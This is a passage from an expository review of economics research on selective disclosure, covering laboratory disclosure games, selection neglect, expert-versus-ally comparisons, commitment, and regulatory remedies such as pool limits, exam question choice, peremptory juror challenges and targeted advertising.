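When n = k, the rule would force senders to reveal the bad balls they prefer to hide, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding good ones. A sender with a yellow urn who draws an A and shows nothing gives the receiver a useful hint, and under the rule she would have to show him the misleading A. For an ideal receiver, the rule would lower informativeness slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

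Real receivers might still gain from a rule that forces every sender to show her ball, because they handle unselected evidence better than silence. The researchers therefore simulated the version with one ball, using 55 per cent equilibrium-like senders, 18 per cent deception-averse senders and 27 per cent in between. They drew the receivers' guesses from distributions that matched the students' own. The simulated informativeness was 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the experiment. It stayed at 0.32 under the rule, but rose to 0.34 when the researchers also assumed that receivers would respond correctly on average to a ball they knew was unselected. The fewer deception-averse senders there are, the more useful the rule would be.

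### Do receivers misjudge the sender?

A receiver may correct too little because he underestimates how selective the sender is. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested this by replacing some senders with a computer.

Their sender is a researcher and their receiver is an evaluator. The project consists of two bins of 50 balls each. Each bin is equally likely to be all red or all blue. The evaluator can either keep a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points or carry out the project and receive one point for every red ball in it. Before she decides, the researcher chooses one bin, and she sees its colour. He earns 100 points if she carries out the project and nothing otherwise.

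In the first half of each session, the researcher chose a bin without knowing either colour. In the second half, he secretly learned the colour of one bin before choosing. His best strategy was to show that bin if it was red and the other if it was blue. Human researchers did this 84 per cent of the time, and a third of them did it in every round.

If the researcher chose blindly, a red bin means the project is worth 75 points on average, because the other bin has an even chance of being red. If he chose with inside knowledge, a red bin means it is worth only 67 points on average, because he may have shown it after finding that the other was blue. A blue bin means the project is worth 25 points on average if he chose blindly, but nothing if he chose with inside knowledge, since he would then show a blue bin only if both were blue. The correct decision therefore changes in two situations,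 and the next table gives the percentage of the time evaluators chose to go ahead in each.

| Situation | Researcher | Blind choice | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points at stake, red bin shown | Correct decision | 100% | 0% |
| | Human | 51% | 46% |
| | Computer | 65% | 46% |
| 10 points at stake, blue bin shown | Correct decision | 100% | 0% |
| | Human | 60% | 43% |
| | Computer | 88% | 37% |

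The evaluators moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Both changes were statistically significant when the researcher was a computer that always followed the best strategy, but neither was when the researcher was human. This suggests that evaluators held back partly because they were unsure what a human researcher would do. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only 18 evaluators and direct comparisons between the two conditions mostly showed no significant difference. The blind choice also always came first, so practice may account for part of the change.

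Because the evaluators corrected too little, researchers profited from selecting. With 70 points at stake, Degan and colleagues calculate that selection raised a researcher's average earnings from 29 to 34 points, although fully rational evaluators would have stopped approving such projects. Evaluators also gained 2 or 3 points from selection when 10 or 40 points were at stake, but lost about 1.6 points when 70 were at stake. The theory predicts gains and losses in the same cases, because an informed choice of bin reveals some of what the researcher knows.

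*Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (Brown and Fragiadakis, 2019) also compared strategically selected evidence with randomly selected evidence. According to Farina and colleagues, neither that experiment nor the one with the bins varied n and k.

A simpler game shows more directly that receivers misjudge senders. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played 45 rounds in which the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number above 1.

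Senders reported more than 90 per cent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 after silence, but at these reporting rates the hidden numbers averaged less than 1.9. A sender with a 2 therefore got a higher guess by staying silent than by reporting it. Senders who had played without feedback knew this, and at the end they estimated the average guess after silence at between 2.1 and 2.3.

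The receivers were much less accurate about the senders. They thought that senders reported only about 27 to 32 per cent of 2s, so they took silence to be better news than it was. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment with the same asymmetry. Senders revealed more bad news when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one, because they expected this to make receivers more suspicious, but it didn't.

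Jin and colleagues also tested whether money or experience would help. When they raised the stakes tenfold for one more round, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. Experience helped if it came with feedback. Receivers who learned the true number after every round guessed 1.9 on average after silence, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated.

The receivers in the urn game also got feedback after every round, but they still guessed too high in the last 15. One likely reason is that their feedback was harder to learn from. Someone who guesses 2.25 and then sees a 1 can tell that he was well off, whereas someone who guesses that an urn is 64 per cent likely to be red learns only whether it was red or yellow. After 15 rounds, the share of red urns he has seen typically differs from the true rate by 13 points by chance, which is more than the 9-point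 error he needs to notice.

### Evidence that never comes to mind

Receivers also make mistakes when there is no sender to misjudge. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) replaced the sender with a computer that followed a published rule, and checked beforehand that every participant understood the rule.

The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and said whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the participant's answer, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Finally, the participant estimated the average.

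In one task, participants estimated the average of six numbers. The first number was 150, so nearly everyone first guessed that the average was above 100. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and left out 50 and 90. Participants knew that the two missing numbers were below 100, so they should have counted each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90. This gives (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110, while averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The 74 participants in this condition answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, with two 70s in place of the missing ones, and answered 110.

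Enke measures neglect on a scale from 0 (correcting fully) to 1 (averaging only the visible numbers). Across all the tasks, participants who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Six practice tasks with feedback didn't reduce neglect.

The average combines two main groups, participants who corrected fully and participants who did not correct at all. About 60 per cent were best described as one or the other. Only about half of participants followed a consistent rule across tasks, and 87 per cent of those corrected either fully or not at all. Very few consistently corrected part of the way.

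This split affects the average loss from selected evidence. Suppose the investor's analyst shows him the highest of 100 figures with normal noise, so that β is 2.51 and V is 0.18. If every investor subtracted two-thirds of β, leaving a third of it, the average loss would be 0.18 + 0.70 = 0.88. If a third of investors subtracted nothing and the others subtracted all of β, the average correction would be the same, but the average loss would be 0.18 + 2.10 = 2.28. A single random figure gives a loss of 1. With a pool of 10, the two losses would be 0.61 and 1.13. The same average correction can therefore leave investors better or worse off than random evidence would, depending on how the mistakes are spread among them.

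Enke then asked why so many people ignore the missing numbers. They might find the correction too hard, or they might never think about the missing numbers. In one test the computer chose at random which numbers to leave out, so participants could simply count each missing one as 100, the overall average. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see, just as often as before.

In another test, everyone who had answered "above 100" knew that any missing number must be a 70. Some participants saw only 130s, while others saw awkward numbers such as 104, 148 and 114. The correction was equally easy for both groups, but the group with the awkward numbers scored 0.2 to 0.3 higher on the neglect scale. The harder arithmetic seems to have distracted them from what was missing. A short on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut neglect by about half, which suggests that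 many participants could make the correction once they thought of it.

### What experiments with a known pool can't show

Farina and colleagues deliberately told their students the size of the pool, n. Without knowing n, a receiver who trusted a message too much might have reasoned correctly from a wrong guess. Telling them n rules this out, so the errors in the experiment come from how people reason about selection.

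Because the students were told n, the experiment also can't show how well people estimate it themselves. Estimating n could be the larger problem outside the laboratory, since an investor who reasons perfectly but badly underestimates the pool can do worse than with a random figure. Farina and colleagues show that their main predictions still hold in a simple case where only the sender knows n, but the students didn't play that version.

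Their students also had help that readers of news or advertising rarely get. After each round they saw every ball the sender had held, including those she had left out. They knew how common each letter was in each urn and that the sender always wanted a high guess. Receivers without this information may correct even less, or they may become suspicious of everything, but these experiments can't show which.

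Receivers in these games also had no personal reason to prefer one belief over another. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet used disclosure games in which the hidden information was sometimes about the receiver. Compared with neutral games, receivers were less sceptical when a sceptical reading would have threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them.

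The senders in all these games wanted the highest guess or an approval, regardless of the truth. None of the games tested whether a sender whose preferences differ only slightly from the receiver's, and who also cares about the receiver's accuracy, would drift towards extreme examples as her pool grows. The urn game also couldn't measure the precision lost in the tails of the noise, because no ball can be better than an A.

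## Which senders and which rules reduce the loss?

The investor's loss can fall a lot if he changes analysts, or if someone changes the rules under which the analyst shows him evidence. But most of the remedies economists have studied help with some kinds of noise and hurt with others.

### An expert or an ally

Suppose the investor can consult one of two analysts. The first, an ally, wants exactly the investment he wants but holds few figures. The second, an expert, has a large pool of figures, but her preference gap is so wide that she always shows the highest one. Haghtalab and colleagues compare the two for a receiver who corrects properly, so the better analyst is the one whose figure has the lower variance.

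With normal noise, an expert with enough figures eventually gives the receiver a more precise figure than an ally does, however far her preferences are from the receiver's. This is because the variance of her highest figure keeps falling as her pool grows. With Laplace noise, if the expert's preferences are far enough from the receiver's, her figure is less precise than that of an ally who holds only two, no matter how many the expert holds. If a random figure has a variance of 1, the figure the ally shows has a variance of 0.25, while the variance of the expert's highest figure never falls below 0.7.

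In the proof, the ally has the advantage of knowing the state. The next table shows how many figures the expert needs to match her in that case.

| Figures the ally holds | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 8 | About 30,000 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 15 | About 10¹⁵ | No number is enough |

In practice, "eventually" can mean never, because no analyst has a million billion economic figures. An ally with ten normal figures beats any hostile expert the investor could find.

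If neither analyst knows the state, the expert compares better with the ally, because an ally with ten figures now makes errors too. The investor's loss from the ally rises from 0.025 to 0.12, which the expert can match with about a thousand figures. With Laplace noise, an ally who has two figures and no other knowledge can't tell which is more representative. If she picks one at random, the investor's loss is 1 and he should go to the expert. With three figures, she shows the middle one, his loss is 0.32, and the ally is again the better choice.

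This comparison assumes the worst case for the expert. An expert who has 100 normally distributed figures, knows the state, and disagrees with the investor by only 0.03 can leave him with a loss of about 0.015, which is lower than his loss with the ally who has ten figures. He would often do best with someone who nearly agrees with him and knows a lot.

Haghtalab and colleagues call the resulting preference for like-minded sources "informational homophily". Their receiver prefers allies because allies' figures are more precise, not because he wants to hear agreeable things, and he can subtract any slant he expects. Whether precision is a good reason to prefer allies depends on the noise. With uniform noise, a hostile expert needs only about 1.4 times as many figures to match an ally's precision, so avoiding her would usually be a mistake. With the power-law noise described earlier, he should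 prefer an ally with a single figure, which has a variance of 1, to an expert who always shows the highest of 100, which has a variance of 11. The expert's extra knowledge then gives him no reason to listen to her, which is the "curse of informedness" from the receiver's side. Under such noise, two investors with opposite leanings could each rationally stay with their own side's analysts.

The experiments add a reason that the model leaves out. With symmetric noise, an ally's figures are right on average, so an investor who never thinks about selection loses nothing by trusting them. The same investor would have a loss of 6.47 if he trusted the highest of 100 normally distributed figures. But he has to know who his allies are, and someone who doesn't notice selection may also be bad at identifying them.

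### A sender who can bind herself

If an analyst commits to a rule and the investor knows it, he subtracts the right amount, and her loss is V + Δ², the variance plus the squared gap. She can't change the gap, so she does best with the rule that has the lowest variance. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this rule is her optimal commitment whatever her gap, and that it also minimizes the investor's loss. With 100 normal figures, a known state and a gap of 1, committing to it reduces her loss from 1.18 to about 1.0003 and his from 0.18 to about 0.0003.

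For large pools with normal or Laplace noise, showing the representative example gives the lowest variance. In small pools the best rule may be slanted, as in the earlier case of three uniform figures and no outside knowledge, where aiming above the midpoint beat showing the middle figure. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that every optimal commitment in this case is biased. The investor can't infer the sender's aims from the slant, because the mirror-image rule, which aims below the midpoint, is equally good. But he needs to know which rule she chose, because the shift is about 0.44 in either direction and a wrong guess would put his estimate off by almost 0.9. A law requiring "balanced" examples would make both the sender and the investor worse off here.

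A sender who promises representative evidence may later gain by breaking the promise. Suppose the investor trusts the analyst to show representative figures until he catches her showing an unrepresentative one, and from then on expects her highest figure every quarter. With 100 normal figures and a gap of 1, she gains about 1 in the quarter she cheats and loses about 0.18 in each quarter after that, so she should keep the promise only if she expects to advise him for at least six more quarters. With a gap of 0.03, she gains 0.0009 by cheating and loses about 0.015 a quarter afterward, so one future quarter is enough to keep her honest. Reputation therefore works best on senders whose gap with the receiver is already small. It also requires the true growth rate to come out later, since he can't catch her otherwise.

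A sender's commitment doesn't always help the receiver. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that Haghtalab and colleagues trace to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender can design any test and commit to reporting its result. Suppose 30 per cent of treatments are good, and a regulator approves one only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. The company's best test passes every good treatment and three-sevenths of the useless ones. Half of the treatments that pass are good, so the regulator approves 60 per cent of all treatments. The regulator's decisions are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she rejected every treatment.

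Haghtalab and colleagues attribute the difference to their sender having to pick from real examples, which limits her power to persuade. The senders' preferences matter at least as much. An analyst with a fixed gap and squared loss would want to reveal everything even if she could design any test, because her loss would still be V + Δ². The company benefits only if it gets approval, so it gains by making weak evidence just strong enough for approval.

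### Showing more, or choosing from less

A rule that makes the sender show more examples never hurts a receiver who reasons correctly, as long as the pool is fixed, but how much it helps depends on the pool. In the urn experiment of Farina and colleagues, showing three balls instead of one helped receivers a great deal when senders held ten balls and made no clear difference when they held fifty. The experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* suggests that letting senders show more does not make receivers more suspicious of what is left out.

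The other approach is to shrink the pool the sender chooses from without changing how many figures are shown. Fishman and Hagerty showed that such rules can make disclosure more informative. In the earlier example, where good figures are rare in a boom and rarer in a slump, an investor who sees one figure chosen from fifty does barely better than guessing. If the analyst had to choose from five figures that someone else named in advance, the investor would be right 71 per cent of the time. Five is the best pool size in this example.

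The same rule would do harm if the figures were growth rates with normal noise. If the sender reports the highest figure, cutting the pool from 100 to 5 would raise the loss from 0.18 to 0.45. With exponential noise, the same cut would lower the loss slightly, from 1.63 to 1.46, and allowing no choice would lower it to 1. A regulator who wants to limit discretion therefore needs to know what kind of noise the evidence has.

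She also needs to enforce the limit, and someone has to choose the five figures before the analyst sees any of them. Farina and colleagues think direct bans on selection are probably unenforceable, because selection is harder to detect than silence, and they warn that indirect measures may backfire. Rules against silence are easier to enforce but don't address selection when the pool is large, as in the urn experiment. Forced disclosure can also change the behavior being reported. Farina and colleagues cite research by Dranove and others, who found that published report cards for heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients and left sicker patients worse off.

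*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) considers a rule under which an editor assigns each source a fixed position in a panel of studies before any results arrive, so a source that suppresses a result leaves its position visibly empty. Giving the unused space to other sources would change the senders' incentives, and the paper treats that as a different game. The paper assumes that receivers take the displayed values at face value and ignore how the senders selected them. It cites experiments such as the urn game in support, but acknowledges that they don't establish the particular averaging rule it assumes. A receiver who asked why a position was empty would learn more from the panel.

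### Letting candidates pick their questions

Some examiners let candidates choose what they are judged on. In the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on the one they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues treat the candidate as a sender, her ability as the state and her performance on each subject as an example. She wants the highest possible grade, so she picks the subject she can speak on best.

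The earlier results for the higher of two figures also apply when a candidate chooses which of two exam questions to answer. If performance varies around ability with normal noise, this choice cuts the examiner's average squared error from 1 to 0.68, provided that she subtracts 0.56 from the mark. With exponential noise, where candidates never fall below a floor set by their ability but occasionally score far above it, a random question is better evidence.

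These figures assume that the questions are equally hard and that candidates can foresee exactly how well they will do. Di Tillio and colleagues note that examiners find it difficult to write equally hard questions. They do relax the second assumption. If the correlation between a candidate's forecast and her actual performance is 0.5, then with normal noise and two questions the examiner's error is 0.92, and the examiner should deduct only 0.28 from the mark. Poor forecasts shrink the effect of choice but don't reverse it, provided that the extra randomness is well behaved, as normal noise is. But if weaker candidates are worse at forecasting, no single deduction will be right for everyone.

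Di Tillio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to clinical trials. A researcher knows how two patients would fare without a new drug. She gives the drug to the healthier one and uses the other as the control. An evaluator wants to estimate the drug's effect. He knows how she assigns the patients, and he knows that health among untreated patients follows a normal distribution with variance 1.

If the researcher had assigned the drug at random, the evaluator's error would be 1, and the control patient's result would not reduce it, since he already knows how untreated patients vary. When she gives the drug to the healthier patient, the evaluator's error from the treated result alone is 0.68. Adding the control result reduces it to about 0.52, because the treated patient must have been healthier than the control, which puts a lower limit on the treated patient's health.

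This result doesn't justify abandoning randomisation, because it assumes that the drug works equally well in everyone and that the evaluator knows how many patients the researcher chose from. If he thinks she picked the healthier of two when she picked the healthiest of 100, his estimate of the effect from the treated result will be about two points too high.

### Reading only one result

If a company may submit as many results as it likes to a regulator, it ends up submitting them all, by the same unraveling as with the sellers' certificates. The regulator learns everything the company knows, but she has to spend time reading every result. Di Tillio and colleagues show that she may do better by refusing to look at more than one.

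Suppose a receiver wants to estimate the effect of a treatment, results have normal noise with variance 1, and she counts the effort of reading one result as equal to 0.04 of squared error. If she reads five random results, her squared error is 0.20 and her reading effort is 0.20, for a total loss of 0.40, the lowest she can reach without selection. If a company runs 100 trials and submits them all, her squared error is only 0.01, but her reading effort is 4, for a total of 4.01. If she accepts only one result and the company sends the best of its 100, her squared error after correcting for the selection is 0.18 and her reading effort is 0.04, for a total of 0.22.

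The company runs extra trials for the same reason the analyst in the rat race buys extra figures, but when the noise is normally distributed, the information it pays for benefits the regulator. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, when trials are cheap enough for the company, this arrangement is better than both reading any number of unselected results and letting the company submit everything.

The proof requires noise whose hazard rate has no upper limit, such as normal noise. With exponential or Gumbel noise, the extra trials wouldn't help her. She must also be able to work out how many trials the company will run, so she needs to know roughly what a trial costs the company. Otherwise she faces the uncertainty about the pool size that raised the investor's loss to 2.16 in the earlier example.

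### Two sides who strike out evidence

In many common-law trials, the lawyers on each side may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, a practice called *peremptory challenge*. Di Tillio and colleagues model a judge who sets a sentence after hearing one juror's opinion. The pool has an odd number of jurors, n, each with an independent and noisy opinion of how guilty the defendant is. The prosecutor wants a heavy sentence and strikes the (n − 1)/2 jurors with the most lenient opinions. The defence strikes the same number with the harshest opinions, which leaves the juror with the median opinion.

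Although neither lawyer wants to inform the judge, together they select something close to the representative example. The next table gives the judge's average squared error with 11 jurors, relative to an error of 1 for a random juror.

| Noise | Highest of 11 | Middle of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Laplace | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | 1.56 | 0.09 |

Heavy tails do no harm here because each side removes the other's outliers. With symmetric noise, the judge doesn't need to subtract anything, so he doesn't have to know how many jurors the lawyers started with. This rule requires the least of the receiver among the rules in this section.

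The general theorem is weaker than the table suggests. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that if the highest and the lowest example are each better than a random one in every decision of the kind they study, the middle example is too. This condition holds for normal and logistic noise. For other noise, they prove only that a random example can't be better than the middle one for every choice between two states. They also assume that both lawyers can predict each juror's opinion. If the lawyers' predictions are noisy but equally good, the middle juror is still better than a random one under similar conditions. If only the prosecutor can predict, the defence strikes out jurors more or less at random, and the judge again hears evidence that one side has selected.

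Opposing senders help less when each shows evidence than when they take turns striking it out. Suppose one analyst wants the investor to buy as much as possible and another wants him to sell as much as possible. Both have the same 100 figures with normal noise, and each shows him one. He sees the highest and the lowest, and their average has a variance of about 0.09, half the loss from one analyst. The two slants cancel, so he doesn't need to know n. If the analysts instead took turns striking out figures until one was left, his loss would be about 0.016, because the middle of the pool varies much less from pool to pool than the extremes do.

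In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that without suitable safeguards, letting opponents cross-examine each other makes a court's decisions worse. They model opponents who gather evidence and choose what to show the court. In one version, each can also cross-examine the other to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant.

### Competing sellers and wary customers

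Sellers now often know which features of a product will appeal to a particular customer. A ski resort, for example, can advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger skiers. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, ask whether customers lose from this targeting and whether privacy laws help them.

In their model, a product has two attributes, and its value to the customer is the sum of what he would get from each. The seller can show him only one. She picks it at random if she has no data on him, and shows the one he will like better if she has collected data. The undisclosed attribute is part of what he is buying, whereas a growth figure matters to the investor only as evidence.

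Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1. A *wary* customer, who expects selection, sees an attribute worth 0.8 and infers that the hidden one is worth between 0 and 0.8, so he values the product at 1.2. An *unwary* customer thinks the seller picked at random and values it at 1.3. If the customer's alternative is worth 1, a wary customer gets 1.125 on average when disclosure is random and 1.148 when it is selective. Selection helps him for the same reason that the higher of two normal figures helps the investor. The unwary customer buys too often but misses fewer good products. With this distribution the two effects cancel, so he still gets 1.125 on average. For bell-shaped distributions, he gains from selection when his alternative is better than the average product and loses when it is worse.

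Selective disclosure can reduce the seller's sales. If the customer's alternative is worth only 0.6, she sells to 90 per cent of customers with random disclosure and to 84 per cent of wary customers with selective disclosure, because they infer from a mediocre best attribute that the other is worse. She would like to promise not to use their data, but customers won't believe her if they can't see whether she uses it. She then collects the data, because her sales would be even lower if she didn't.

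A law that requires the seller to ask for consent solves her problem, because customers know that she has no data if she doesn't ask. She then goes back to random disclosure, and the customer's expected value falls from 1.032 to 1.005. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that even this mild privacy rule can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Stronger competition removes the danger, because a seller with many good rivals needs customers who value her product very highly, and selective disclosure produces more of them.

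Competition also protects unwary customers. If several similar sellers all show their better attribute, an unwary customer overrates every product in the same way. He still picks the product with the highest disclosed attribute, as a wary customer would. This protection disappears if only one seller has data on him, since he then overrates only her product.

The conclusions change when sellers can set a personal price for each customer. A monopolist can charge an unwary customer everything the customer thinks the product is worth, so with the attributes above and no worthwhile alternative, the customer overpays by about 0.17 on average. With two sellers, the winner can charge the difference between her product and her rival's. Selective disclosure makes the two products look more different to wary customers, who pay more and end up worse off. Unwary customers pay less than wary ones. If the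 two disclosed attributes are worth 0.9 and 0.7, a wary customer sees a difference of 0.3 and an unwary one sees 0.2, so teaching customers to be suspicious would benefit the sellers. With enough sellers, competition keeps prices down and customers gain from selection. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore find that, when similar firms can set personal prices, a ban on collecting data helps customers only if competition is weak.
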